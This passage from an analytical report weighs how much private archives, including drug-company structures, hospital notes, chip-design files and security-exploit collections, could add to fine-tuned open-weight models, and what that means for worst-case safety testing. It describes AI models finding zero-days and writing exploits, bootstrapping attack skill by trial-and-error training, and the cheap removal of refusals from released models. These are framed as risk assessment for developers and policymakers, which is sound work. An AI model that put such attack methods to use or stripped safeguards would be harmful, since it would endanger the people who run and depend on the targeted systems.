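Scores depend heavily on the test. Several models place more than 75% of molecules correctly on a standard public test, but Boltz-2 placed 36.5% correctly on the companies' structures. Those structures came from the same five companies as the training data, so the joint model may have had an advantage that it would lose on structures from other sources. The project's researchers had not published results on the public tests or comparisons with the newest rival systems.

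The five companies tried to keep the test fair by choosing test structures from projects that the others were unlikely to have worked on. A company's test structures would be too easy if another company had trained on nearly identical ones, but the companies can't simply compare their collections to check. *Splitting chemical structure data sets for federated privacy-preserving machine learning* explains that even the fact that two companies have similar molecules is a trade secret.

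Some support also comes from a competitor, Gabriele Corso, who runs the company behind Boltz. He told reporters that his team saw a clear improvement when it fine-tuned its own model on drug companies' private data.

The gain in the table came from training on five archives together. The joint model beat every model that a company had trained only on its own structures, so a thief with one company's archive would get a smaller gain.

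Amsen reported in *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* (April 2026) that the companies' training would improve the public version of OpenFold3 for everyone, but Apheris now says that the weights belong to the participating companies. The companies might be able to release the weights without revealing their structures, since attempts to recover private data from the finished model found no usable leak. Eli Lilly already does something similar, giving small biotech companies free use of 18 models built on proprietary data that 网易 values at $1 billion. It vets the companies first, and Amsen reports that only about 50 of more than 600 applicants had been accepted.

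### Ten companies and a much smaller gain

MELLODDY, an earlier project that ran from 2019 to 2022, had far more data but a much less impressive result. Ten drug companies jointly trained a model to predict how molecules behave in laboratory tests. They used more than 2.6 billion confidential measurements covering over 21 million compounds, according to the review *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*.

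The review puts the improvement at 4% on one kind of prediction and 2% on another. The measure is called "proximity to perfection", and on the natural reading it counts how much of the distance to a perfect score the new model covers. A company whose own model scored 0.70 out of 1 would then have moved up to

0.70 + 0.04 × (1 − 0.70) = 0.712.

The companies gained somewhat more in coverage. A measure of how many molecules the models could handle with confidence rose by a median of 12%.

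Each company compared the joint model with one it had already trained on its own confidential records. The 4% therefore measures what nine other companies' archives add to a company's own large archive, not the full value of private chemistry data. The OpenFold3 project started from a model with no private data, which is much closer to the position of a developer running a worst-case test.

Andrew Buchanan, a former AstraZeneca scientist, told Amsen that with MELLODDY, "if you put a lot of data in, you didn't get much out." Companies that contributed little got more. This would make sense if the first few thousand relevant records are worth a lot and later ones progressively less. In that case, a developer with no such records would be missing the most valuable ones.

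The technology may also explain some of the difference. MELLODDY used a shallow neural network, and 网易 attributes the newer project's larger gain mainly to a better base model, more mature engineering and improvements in federated learning. If so, the same archive can become more useful as open models improve. A developer that tested a model in 2022 and found that outside data added little would have had little reason to assume the same in 2026.

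### Why industrial chemistry records can disappoint

The two projects also used different kinds of records. A protein structure lists the positions of its atoms and means much the same thing in every laboratory, while a measurement of how strongly a molecule acts depends on the test setup. According to the same review, joint training does not remove differences in terminology or test design between companies. Marti Head of Amgen told Amsen that data on antibodies and similar drugs have this problem, because companies collect the data under different conditions and in different formats.

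Even the protein structures needed a lot of preparation, because the five companies had stored theirs under different conventions. Before training began, their scientists had to agree on a common format, which structures to include and how good a structure had to be. NetEase calls this the hardest part of the training. Someone who stole the data would have to do the same work without anyone to explain what the column headings meant.

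According to *Federated Learning in Computational Toxicology*, private data are likely to be cleaner than public data, but also smaller or narrower, since a company studies the chemicals that its business needs. That narrowness limits a model because, as *A Simple Framework for Collaborative Development of Predictive Models* explains, its predictions are reliable only for substances similar enough to those it trained on. Ola Engkvist, who worked on MELLODDY at AstraZeneca, considers the lack of variety in the data the bottleneck.

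Laboratory notebooks can be even harder to use. Suppose a company trains a model on twenty years of electronic notebooks to predict reaction yields. Its chemists wrote the entries as reminders to themselves. One recorded a yield of 40% but forgot to add that he had stopped the reaction early. Another left out the stirring speed because everyone in the building used the same one. The training data then contains different yields for the same ingredients, with no recorded reason for the difference. More entries with the same omissions won't help much.

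This is a weakness in the objection to the bounding claim. The details missing from laboratory notes are often the ones everyone there takes for granted, and a beginner would need those most. The brewery's logs would be much less useful if nobody had recorded that the fourth tank runs warm.

Company records, however, contain failures, which public sources tend to lack. Four companies are now training a second joint model, AISB Bind, to predict how tightly a molecule attaches to its protein. Apheris' *AISB Network Launches AISB Bind to Improve Prediction of How Molecules Bind* says that the training data include a very large number of molecules that did not bind in experiments. A model needs such examples to learn to distinguish molecules that bind from those that don't. The public literature has relatively few of them because negative results make less interesting papers.

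Public data may eventually catch up with private data. The British government funds OpenBind, which aims to publish more than 500,000 structures of proteins with attached molecules within five years, about 25 times as many as the five companies used. It released its first batch in August 2026. A developer could use data like these in its next worst-case test. But publication makes the problem worse for open-weight models that have already been released, because anyone can then train them on data their developers never had.

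### Hospital notes against much larger models

NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York, has a far larger text archive than any laboratory. *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes Lang1, a family of language models trained on 80 billion tokens from NYU Langone patients' records and 627 billion tokens from the internet. The private text made up about 11% of the total.

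They tested the models on five predictions that matter for running a hospital:

- whether a patient will be back within 30 days
- whether a patient will die within 30 days
- how long a patient will stay
- which other illnesses belong in the patient's coded record
- whether an insurer will refuse to pay

The score for these tasks, AUROC, measures how well a model ranks cases. For example, it is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who came back within 30 days than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random guessing would score 50%.

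Without fine-tuning, the models did badly on every task except predicting death, scoring from 36.6% to 71.7% on the other four. Models specialised for medicine also did poorly, so exposure to medical text was evidently not enough.

After fine-tuning, the 1-billion-parameter version of Lang1 outperformed general models up to 671 times its size that had not been fine-tuned, by 1.66% to 23.66%. When Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned the general models too, Lang1 still outperformed models up to 70 times its size, by 3.64% to 6.75%.

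The smaller range is a reasonable estimate of what pretraining on the notes added, because the fine-tuned general models had also been trained on the tasks. Having seventy times as many parameters did not make up for the missing notes. The larger range also includes the benefit of training on real cases. A developer with no hospital data would lack both the notes and these cases, although it could fine-tune on any public cases it found.

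The smaller range may even be too low for the bounding claim. Jiang and colleagues trained Lang1 themselves, but the kind of outsider we worry about would download a large open-weight model and train it on the notes. That model would have both its original general ability and what it learned from the private text, and might well beat both Lang1 and the general models.

The size of the archive supports the opposite conclusion. At eighty billion tokens, it contains about 40,000 times as much text as the thousand protocols held by the laboratory in the previous section. It seems unlikely that anyone has a text archive nearly that large about a hazardous procedure. The study does not show how much of the gain would remain with a hundredth of the notes.

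General models have been slow to catch up with specialist models in this field. In 2023, *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* reported that clinical models with only 345 million parameters substantially outperformed large general models given instructions and examples in the prompt. The general models of late 2025 were much stronger, but fine-tuned specialists still outperformed them. That comparison predates the strongest general models of 2026.

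*Generalist embedding models are better at short-context clinical semantic search* (2024) found that general models outperformed specialized medical models at searching short medical texts by meaning. This makes sense because the texts supply the medical facts, so the model mainly has to recognize when two phrases mean the same thing, and a model trained on more varied text should be better at that.

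### Chip design and finance

Nvidia showed early on what a company can do with an open-weight model and its own files. For *ChipNeMo* (2023), it continued pretraining Meta's Llama 2 on 24 billion tokens of chip-design documents and code. It then fine-tuned the model on about 57,000 examples, some of them ordinary public chat data, according to *ChipAlign* (2024).

The largest ChipNeMo model had 70 billion parameters. It beat GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, at answering engineers' questions and at writing scripts for chip-design software. It was competitive with GPT-4, but not better, at summarising and analysing bug reports. Nvidia's researchers report that the training did not damage the model's general abilities.

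So a derivative of a weaker open model outperformed a stronger closed one on some narrow tasks. Nvidia had also adapted the search system that supplied the model with documents, which may partly explain the model's success with engineers' questions.

The results do not show how a general model from 2026 would do. It would probably beat GPT-4 on all three tasks, and it might well beat the old ChipNeMo on bug reports. But general progress would not reveal the name of a command that exists only in a company's internal tools. A newer model could learn the name if Nvidia put the manual in the prompt, but someone without the manual would not have that option.

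*BloombergGPT* (2023) is a more famous but much less useful example. Bloomberg, which sells financial data, trained a model with about 50 billion parameters on 708 billion tokens. *FinGPT* (2023) reports that it surpassed existing models by a substantial margin on a range of financial tasks.

That margin is hard to attribute to Bloomberg's private data. *A Comprehensive Survey on Integrating Large Language Models with Knowledge-Based Methods* (2025) describes the financial part of the training set as a mix of the company's own datasets, web pages, news, press releases and regulatory filings. Another developer could collect much of this material, and general models train on more of it every year, so any lead that rests on public filings and news should shrink as those models improve. BloombergGPT also appeared in the same month as GPT-4, so the models it beat belonged to an earlier generation.

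Bloomberg tested the model on five public financial benchmarks, 42 general ones and 12 internal tasks. We would learn the most about the private data from the internal tasks, but outsiders can't repeat them.

*FinGPT* points out that financial knowledge goes out of date quickly, so Bloomberg would have to keep retraining its model. Records of how to carry out a chemical process age much more slowly. *FinGPT* also estimates that Bloomberg's training run cost $2.67 million for 650,000 processor-hours, or about $4.10 an hour. At that rate, the drug companies' work on OpenFold3 would have cost about $240,000, although the two projects probably used different processors. Fine-tuning somebody else's model is much cheaper than building one, which is why open weights matter to people who have data but not much money.

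### Where private records help most

Private records seem to help most when a task depends on facts found only in them, and least when it depends on general skill. The chip-design results fit this well, because a script has to use the right commands, while a bug report already contains much of what a person needs to summarise it.

The hospital results partly fit this explanation. A general model can read in a patient's notes that he is gravely ill, so it is not surprising that predicting death was the exception. Whether a particular insurer will refuse a claim depends more on the insurer's habits, which a model could learn only from past claims. General models' poor results at coding a patient's other illnesses are harder to explain, because the coding rules are public.

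Lang1 also performed well at a health system outside NYU Langone. It had apparently learned things about patients and clinical notes that apply more widely but are hard to learn from public text. An advantage based only on local facts, such as which ward is slow to discharge patients, should have disappeared at the other health system. Such transfer makes private archives more worrying, because they can help with problems their owners never worked on.

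Nobody outside the companies in MELLODDY had their measurements, yet the gain was still small, so it does not fit the simple version of the pattern. For the pattern to hold, the person doing the training must also lack similar records, and the records must be consistent enough for a model to learn from them.

After seeing that records helped with a task, we may wrongly conclude that the task depended on them. A fairer test would predict the gain in advance, and AISB Bind will make this possible when it finishes in early 2027. It uses measurements from different companies without manually converting them to a common standard. If inconsistent records were the main reason for MELLODDY's small gain, AISB Bind should improve less than OpenFold3 did, unless its newer methods can handle the inconsistency.

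The protein results, like the SHP2 measurements, are mainly relevant to OpenAI's Critical threshold. For the High threshold, the closest case among these projects is ChipNeMo's assistant, which used a company's internal documents to answer practical questions. Its success suggests that internal know-how can carry over into a model's answers. But its users were engineers, who could recognise a bad answer and already knew how to do most of the job.

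### Why published gains can mislead

Companies are more likely to announce a project that worked than one that failed. If twenty firms train models on their archives and three get good results, we may hear only about those three. But a company whose records gave it a large advantage has a strong reason to keep quiet, which biases the public evidence in the other direction.

This matters less for the bounding claim, because a single large gain can refute it. The published successes don't reliably show how much most companies would gain from training on their files, but they are reasonable evidence that large gains sometimes happen.

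Weak baselines are a more serious problem, because they can make a gain appear where there is none. A score of 36.6% on the hospital tasks is worse than chance. A model that scores this badly may have misunderstood the question, and a better prompt might raise its score without any private data. This is a reason to give more weight to Lang1's lead over the fine-tuned general models, which is much smaller than its largest lead over those that were not fine-tuned.

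Most of these organisations also wrote their own tests. Jiang and colleagues built theirs from 668,331 notes in patients' records, and the five drug companies used their own structures. Private tests are hard to avoid when the question is about private data, but they make projects difficult to compare. Stanford researchers have complained that AI models for healthcare lack shared datasets and methods of evaluation.

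A model that predicts an organisation's records well may be of little use for anything else. For example, much of the value of hospital notes is in forecasting what will happen to the same hospital's next patient. None of these projects measured whether using the model made people better at practical work. ChipNeMo came closest, but its researchers evaluated the model's answers and scripts rather than the resulting chips.

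## Exploit collections and training by trial in software

A drug company's archive is valuable partly because every result in it required an experiment. Testing an attack on software usually takes much less time and money. Someone with a copy of the program can run it on their own computer, try the attack and often see within minutes whether it worked. A model can do this thousands of times and learn from the attempts that succeed. If this training works well enough, a developer can make up for a missing exploit collection much more easily than for missing laboratory notebooks.

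### What a private collection contains

Public databases describe known software flaws and rate how serious they are. Players in capture-the-flag competitions publish write-ups of how they solved the challenges. But these sources cover only flaws that somebody has disclosed or planted, and a write-up mostly gives the solution, without the failed attempts that came before it.

A private collection can include working exploits for zero-days. It may also contain failed attempts, with the operators' notes on what went wrong and what they tried next.

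The security firm Alias Robotics owns a private record of the second kind. Mayoral-Vilches (2026), who works there, describes 230,935 sessions in which people used the firm's free software to do security work with AI models. The software sends these sessions to the firm unless the user opts out. The sessions include failed steps and users' corrections, and the word "error" appears in users' prompts more than four times as often as "success". The firm shares the collection only with partners and selected customers.

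Mayoral-Vilches argues that no public dataset captures such long, messy work, and that a shortage of expert examples holds models back more than a lack of basic ability. His firm stands to benefit if that is true. The sessions also show people working with AI models, sometimes on practice exercises, so they are not a collection of zero-days.

### Using an exploit and learning from it

A working exploit for an unknown flaw is dangerous without any AI, because its owner can use it, sell it or give it away. A model that had memorised the exploit would only reproduce what the owner already has. The exploit matters to the bounding claim only if a model can learn something more general from it, such as how to find flaws that aren't in the collection.

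An exploit loses most of its value as a weapon once people have installed a fix. What it teaches should stay useful longer, because programmers keep making similar mistakes, but the fix also makes much of that public. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) call a published fix "a roadmap to the bug". They gave Anthropic's Mythos model a list of 100 known flaws in Linux. It selected 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of them.

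A capable model can rebuild part of a private exploit collection from public information. This works only for flaws that somebody has already disclosed, but Carlini and colleagues point out that such flaws cause a large share of real-world harm because many people are slow to install fixes.

### How a model makes its own training data

Suppose a model succeeds at a task once in 100 attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 500 is

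1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%.

An automatic check picks out the successful attempt for reinforcement learning. The model then succeeds more often, which produces more examples.

If the model succeeds only once in a million attempts, 500 attempts will almost certainly all fail, so the model has no success to learn from. Private examples could be very useful because they might raise the chance of success enough for training by trial to begin.

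One experiment gives some support to this idea. According to Mayoral-Vilches, another group trained a small model on more than 500 expert walkthroughs of security exercises. Before training, the model scored 3.0% on one test and 7.5% on another. Learning to copy the walkthroughs did not change either score. When the group added reinforcement learning, including live practice, the scores rose to 24.2% and 15.0%.

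Mayoral-Vilches credits the copying stage with about 15 points of the gain on the first test, because a model without it scored only 9.1%. But by his own description, that model had no live practice either, so these figures can't show how much of the gain came from each stage. The examples may have given the live practice a useful start.

Another group used software to generate practice systems and trained a model with only 4 billion parameters on them. The model succeeded 95.8% of the time on 12 scenarios held out of training, within 1.7 percentage points of Claude Opus 4.6, a far more general model. The test covered one narrow skill, but a developer could generate similar practice material for its own worst-case test without access to anyone's private files.

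Recorded sessions also have a weakness as training data, because models can partly learn the format of their tools instead of the task. Mayoral-Vilches cites a study of 16 environments in which models trained on recordings performed much worse after small changes to that format.

### Where automatic checking fails

Automatic checks work best on flaws that make a program misuse its memory, because standard tools can detect such misuse reliably. Carlini and colleagues report that an earlier Claude model found 112 of these flaws in the Firefox browser, all of which were real.

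Other flaws give no such signal. If a login page lets the wrong person in, the program doesn't crash and may be running exactly as written. To recognise the flaw, the model needs information about what the page was supposed to do. Carlini and colleagues say they could no longer confirm findings of this kind with near-perfect accuracy. A collection of human-confirmed cases would be more useful here, although Mythos still found many such flaws.

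Defended networks are also hard to practise on, because an attacker can copy a program but can't copy another organisation's security team. Operators' notes about what defenders notice come from experience on real networks, where a failed attempt may alert someone. These notes may be harder to replace than the exploits.

### What Mythos and the network tests show

According to Anthropic, Mythos had found thousands of zero-days by April 2026, including some in every major operating system and browser. The oldest one the company described was 27 years old.

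Mythos was also far better than its predecessor, Opus 4.6, at turning flaws into exploits. Given flaws in an older version of Firefox, Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos produced 181 working exploits. Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" Mythos for this, and they credit general improvements in coding, reasoning and working unaided.

A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. Someone with that budget may not need an existing exploit collection. The search can also make such collections less valuable, since Mythos may find a flaw that somebody was keeping secret and the software's maker may then fix it.

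This is strong evidence that a model can find flaws without having seen them in its training data, but weaker evidence that private data contributed nothing. Anthropic said it didn't explicitly train for hacking, but a general model's data could include licensed security reports or private code even if nobody intended to build a hacking model. Anthropic's silence about such data doesn't show that it used none.

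Companies that serve closed models also receive a lot of security work from their customers. In Alias Robotics' collection, Anthropic's and OpenAI's models together handled about 41% of the requests. A large developer may therefore have access to more private security data than most outsiders, though this doesn't show that either company trained on those requests.

Outsiders could check little of Anthropic's account when it appeared, because more than 99% of the flaws were still unfixed. Professional reviewers whom Anthropic hired looked at 198 of the reports and gave 89% of them exactly the same severity rating as the model had.

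The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos independently. One of its tests, a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones, requires an attacker to complete 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos was the first model to complete all the steps, in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version succeeded in 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3.

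These results support the view that a general model can carry out a long attack without a specialist's archive. But AISI gave the models access to the network at the start and built a route through it. The network had no active defenders, and the models faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. The test therefore can't show whether operators' notes would help against a well-defended network.

### A strong open model that could not finish an exploit

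OpenAI's cyber test of gpt-oss used capture-the-flag challenges and no real zero-days, and the model mostly failed for reasons that had little to do with security knowledge. A year later, Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was much better at long tasks. In a joint test by AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), K3 completed The Last Ones once in 10 attempts and reached step 17 on average (CAISI, 2026).

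K3 did much worse at writing exploits. On 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, it never took full control of the target. The leading American models did so on 20, on average. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, from the security firm Irregular, found a similar pattern. K3 made progress on the firm's hardest set of challenges but had no verified solutions.

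The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that missing data may explain this. A US official has accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of an Anthropic model. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so those outputs would contain little about exploits. K3 could have gained general skill without skill at exploits, which an outsider with a good exploit collection might be able to add.

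That is a journalist's inference from an unproven accusation. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 also almost never wrote a working exploit without help, even though it had no such problem with blocked outputs. Mythos overcame the same weakness a couple of months later, through general improvement if Anthropic's account is right. K3 may be at the stage Opus 4.6 had reached, although the two models took different tests. To find out, someone would have to train K3 on exploit data and compare it with a version trained for just as long on other code.

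Thinking Machines Lab hypothesises that some dangerous knowledge has to come from particular documents. This might apply to exploits too, but the lab's main example was biology, where a model can't check its answers by running a program. The lab also notes that the winning team in the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, fine-tuned a model to find and fix flaws, though the win doesn't show how much the fine-tuning helped.

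### What security companies gain from their own data

Cisco's *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (2025) contains some of the clearest measurements. Cisco researchers continued pretraining Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on security text and tested the result, Foundation-Sec-8B.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Foundation-Sec-8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about cyber threats | 62.3% | 66.2% | 67.8% |
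| Matching a flaw to its type | 63.0% | 72.0% | 70.9% |
| General security knowledge (CyberMetric) | 84.8% | 84.8% | 91.8% |
| General security knowledge (SecBench) | 73.5% | 72.3% | 83.2% |

The extra training added 9 points on one test and 4 on another, but nothing on the two tests of general knowledge. A larger general model with no special training did better on three of the four tests.

Cisco calls the training data proprietary, but Mayoral-Vilches describes it as text that Cisco collected from the web and filtered, so most of it should be available to any developer willing to do the same work. If so, these gains show the value of choosing relevant text but give little evidence of what secret text would add.

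A later version of Cisco's model can reason through a problem before answering. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares it with GPT-5 on ten security tests. Cisco's model scored higher at matching flaws to their types, by 75.3% to 72.8%. It also led by 0.3 points on a version of this test with newer flaws, which is too close to call. GPT-5 scored higher on the other eight. Beating GPT-5 on even one test is impressive for a model with 8 billion parameters, but none of the tests involved breaking into a system.

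The details of a company's test can also affect the ranking. Yang, Li and colleagues explain that many answers from DeepHat, a rival security model, were invalid because it often failed to put them on the last line, which their software read answers from. A model may score low in such a comparison only because it ignores formatting instructions.

Google's Sec-Gemini is a better example of private data. It draws on records from Mandiant, which investigates break-ins, and VirusTotal, which checks suspicious files. In *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025), Sec-Gemini came first on knowledge of cyber threats. But a 20-billion-parameter model that the study's researchers had trained beat it at linking bug reports to the underlying weaknesses, and so did their model with only 4 billion. This fits the hospital and chip-design results, where private records helped most with facts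 found only in them. (The researchers were testing their own models, so the size of their win deserves some suspicion.)

Newer specialist models continue this pattern. On public security tests, *MiST* (September 2026) reports large improvements over its base models and scores competitive with those of larger general models.

Alias Robotics has tested its specialised security model, alias1, on a set of simulated networks, a task closer to real attacks. In *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), alias1 solved 50% of them, up from 30% for its predecessor. Even on the company's own test, this only matched Claude Sonnet 4.5, a general model that was soon out of date. The result doesn't show how much private data contributed to alias1's score, because the base model and the training method matter too.

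### Industrial equipment is harder to practise on

Industrial control systems run pumps, valves and power supplies. Their software may work only on the manufacturer's hardware, and its effects depend on the plant around it. Someone practising on a single controller can't see how a boiler connected to it would respond, and a failed attempt might break expensive equipment. Learning by trial is therefore slower and costs more, as it does in brewing. Private records from manufacturers and plants are probably harder to replace than a collection of browser exploits.

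Secret source code is less of an obstacle than it used to be. Mythos still needed a copy of the finished program, but Carlini and colleagues report that it could reconstruct plausible source code from that copy, and that it found flaws in closed-source operating systems and phone software this way.

In April 2026, Mythos failed to complete Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated industrial network. The model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing parts, so AISI did not take the failure as evidence that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. By May, the newer version of Mythos had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

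That result weakens the claim that industrial systems are safe from general models. It provides less evidence about real plants, because AISI built Cooling Tower as a simulation that a model could attempt many times. A model can't practise that way on a plant that nobody has simulated, and a realistic simulation may depend on private records.

### Does general progress outrun a data advantage?

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, trailed the best closed models by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025. AISI matched each with a closed model that performed about equally well and counted the months between their releases.

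Kimi K3 has since done better than either on the tests it took. Moonshot released it a little over three months after Anthropic announced Mythos, and it too completed The Last Ones, though only once in 10 attempts. It failed to write full exploits, which shows that the gap can be much wider on one skill than on another. AISI also warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the jump made by Mythos and GPT-5.5.

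We can get a rough idea of how much time a data advantage is worth. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a leading model could complete 80% of the time was doubling every 4.7 months. (It measures length by how long a human expert would take.) If an archive let a model handle tasks f times as long, general progress would match the gain in about

4.7 × log₂(f) months.

An archive that let a model manage tasks 1.5 times as long would be equivalent to a little under three months of progress at the trend rate, and one that doubled the length would be equivalent to 4.7 months. Mythos and GPT-5.5 exceeded this trend, so the same archive may now be equivalent to less time.

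On this measure, general progress would soon overtake any one fine-tuned model unless its archive were extraordinarily good. But the archive's owner can also train the next open model on it. The owner loses the advantage only when new models already have the knowledge the archive would add, or can acquire it by trial. That seems likely to happen early for common flaws in software that anyone can download, and much later for industrial equipment and defended networks.

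A few months can also matter a good deal. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. It tested the open models without trying to draw out their full ability, and says its results probably understate it slightly. A derivative trained on a good private archive could be closer to the frontier than the estimate suggests. If the archive doubled the length of the tasks the model could handle, the gap would shrink by 4.7 months, which is most of AISI's upper estimate and all of its lower one.

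## Who holds such data, and how an assessment could allow for it

A private archive can put a derivative months ahead of other open models, but only if someone trains on it. Most people who own such records have ordinary jobs and no wish to build anything dangerous. How much a developer should worry depends on which holders could train a good model, which might want to cause harm, and which would publish the result.

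The table gives rough judgements, based on the projects described so far and on how each kind of holder makes its living.

| Holder | Data | Skill and computing power | Motive to cause harm | Chance of publishing weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug and chemical companies | Large archives, including failures | High at big drug companies, mixed elsewhere | Very low | Low |
| Contract laboratories | The same steps repeated for many clients | Usually modest | Very low | Low, since clients own the results |
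| Universities | Small, varied, often badly organised | High skill, limited computing | Very low | High |
| Security firms | Exploits and records of break-ins | High | Low, but they build attack tools for honest reasons | Moderate |
| Governments | The largest secret collections | High, or they can buy it | Varies by country | Low for secrets, higher for science |
| Thieves and leakers | Whatever they could copy | Varies | Highest | Hard to predict |

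### Who could train on private records

Drug companies have shown that they can train models on private data, and they tend to restrict access to those models. The five that jointly trained OpenFold3 keep the weights to themselves, and Eli Lilly vets the firms that use its models. A model trained on a company's secret results could help a rival. Chemical manufacturers have the same reason to restrict access, and their production records may be more relevant to a hazardous process. Fewer of them probably employ people who can train models, though they could hire some.

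A contract laboratory, which runs experiments or makes materials for other companies, may have carried out the same difficult step for fifty clients and seen it fail in more ways than any one client has. The laboratory would probably break its contracts and lose its business if it trained a public model on those records, but an employee who left with a copy would have less to lose by doing so.

A single university group usually has a much smaller archive. Its successful results tend to be published, so its private data is mostly failures and practical details. But academics routinely share models, and OpenFold3 came from a university laboratory. Limited computing power may not stop them, since restoring the missing viral data to the largest protein model cost under $80.

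Security firms have a legitimate reason to train a model to break into systems, because clients pay them to find weaknesses before criminals do. Cisco published the weights of its first security model, but most of that model's training text apparently came from the public web. A firm that published the weights of a model trained on its best private exploits would be giving away what it sells.

Governments can afford everything else on the list. In an interview with RAND, Guerra says model safeguards might stop a lone actor but won't slow a sophisticated state that already has a bioweapons programme. Such a state has experts and hardly needs a model that helps beginners. Its archives may matter more if they leak than if it keeps them. The 2017 WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals and companies worldwide, relied on an exploit widely believed to have leaked from the US National Security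 Agency.

A thief has the strongest motive but often understands the records least. An archive leaked online improves developers' future tests but makes the models they have already released more dangerous, as OpenBind's planned publications would.

### A legitimate firm can do the hardest part for an attacker

An attacker does not need private data if a well-meaning company has already trained a model on its own data and published the weights. Suppose that 1,000 organisations could each train a capable specialist model on their records, that one in 1,000 wants to cause harm, and that one in 50 publishes its weights. We should then expect one malicious model and about 20 public ones. These numbers are invented, but publishing a model is surely much more common than wanting to cause harm with it.

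In METR's example of a biology start-up, anyone who downloads the company's model could misuse it. The model will usually be less dangerous than one built for harm, because the company trains it for ordinary work, may filter out records that look hazardous, and has no reason to remove the model's refusals. But a later user can cheaply remove the refusals and then train the model further on hazardous tasks. That user starts from a model that already contains the company's know-how, whereas the developer's test started from the original release.

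Casper and colleagues cite cases of people fine-tuning language models for malicious tasks and then distributing them. They also report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Many people who use these tools presumably could not have modified the models themselves.

A company with a risky specialist model could offer controlled access instead of publishing the weights. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes tiers of access based on the tool's risk, with criteria for who counts as a legitimate user and ways to verify them. Lilly's vetting is a commercial version of this. Controlled access takes staff and money that a two-person start-up or a university group may not have, while uploading the weights to a public site costs almost nothing.

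### Private data change hands

Developers can also get data from outsiders, which should shrink the outsiders' advantage. OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab both get some training data from third parties, but their descriptions of it are too vague to show whether either has bought laboratory notebooks or plant records.

If a developer buys the brewery's logs and uses them only in its worst-case test, the test becomes more accurate, but the public gets no benefit from them. If the developer also pretrains the open-weight model on the logs, the brewery loses its data advantage, because everyone who downloads the model gets part of the benefit. The bounding claim is then more likely to be true, but only because the released model is more capable.

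The US government is moving data on a much larger scale. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 with an executive order (Federal Register, 2025) that calls for training scientific models on federal datasets collected over decades. *White House Orders AI for Science* lists Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI among the private partners that will work with government researchers to train models on proprietary federal data.

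The Department of Energy, which runs the programme, demonstrated its platform in July 2026. According to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform*, partners ranging from laboratories to private businesses will be able to sign in and use datasets from the national laboratories. By the time of the demonstration, the department had announced 278 awards to teams from 342 institutions. By October, the first year's total had reached 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

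This helps AI companies inside the programme include more data in their tests. It also creates hundreds of new potential holders of such data. A developer outside the programme, such as Moonshot in China, presumably gets no access, so the gap between the data it has and the data others have may grow.

The department also plans to publish the weights of Genesis-Science-1, a model it is developing with the AI company Arcee for fields including biology and materials (Bennet, 2026, *DOE Seeks Input for Genesis Mission Initiative to Build Open-Weight AI Models*). Outside organisations can apply to contribute to its pretraining and fine-tuning, with a new round about every three months. If laboratories contribute unpublished records, anyone who downloads the model will get some of what it learned from those records.

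Most federal science is unrelated to weapons, and these accounts do not show which datasets partners can use. LawAI, which studies law and AI, still sees the programme as a chance to modernise oversight of research with both peaceful and harmful uses.

Classified data are shared under tighter rules. Agencies have mostly let models look documents up without training on them. Fortune (2026) explains that the secrets stay in an isolated store, which the model can consult without the provider getting a copy. In March 2026, The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* described a plan to train a copy of a model on secret data inside an accredited data centre. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would need security clearance to see them.

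Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* says the models would be separate versions for military use. The secret data should therefore stay out of the companies' public models and out of any worst-case test run on ordinary company computers. However, the plan creates a new target for theft, since a leaked military model would carry some of the secret knowledge in its weights.

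### Testing on borrowed records

A developer could measure the advantage of private data directly by borrowing a private archive. It would fine-tune one copy of its model on its own hazardous data plus the archive, and another on the same hazardous data plus an equal amount of public text from the archive's field. If it trains both copies with the same method and computing power, the difference in their scores shows how much the private records add.

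The owner could train the model on its own computers, as in the OpenFold3 project, without handing over the records. It could then send out only the scores and delete the model. An accredited centre like the Pentagon's could do the same for secret data. OpenAI has already made a similar arrangement on a small scale, using unpublished measurements from outside scientists to test Astra.

The obstacles are mostly about incentives. A chemical company has little to gain from learning that its files would help someone build a weapon, and its lawyers may prefer not to know. Criminal groups won't share their exploits.

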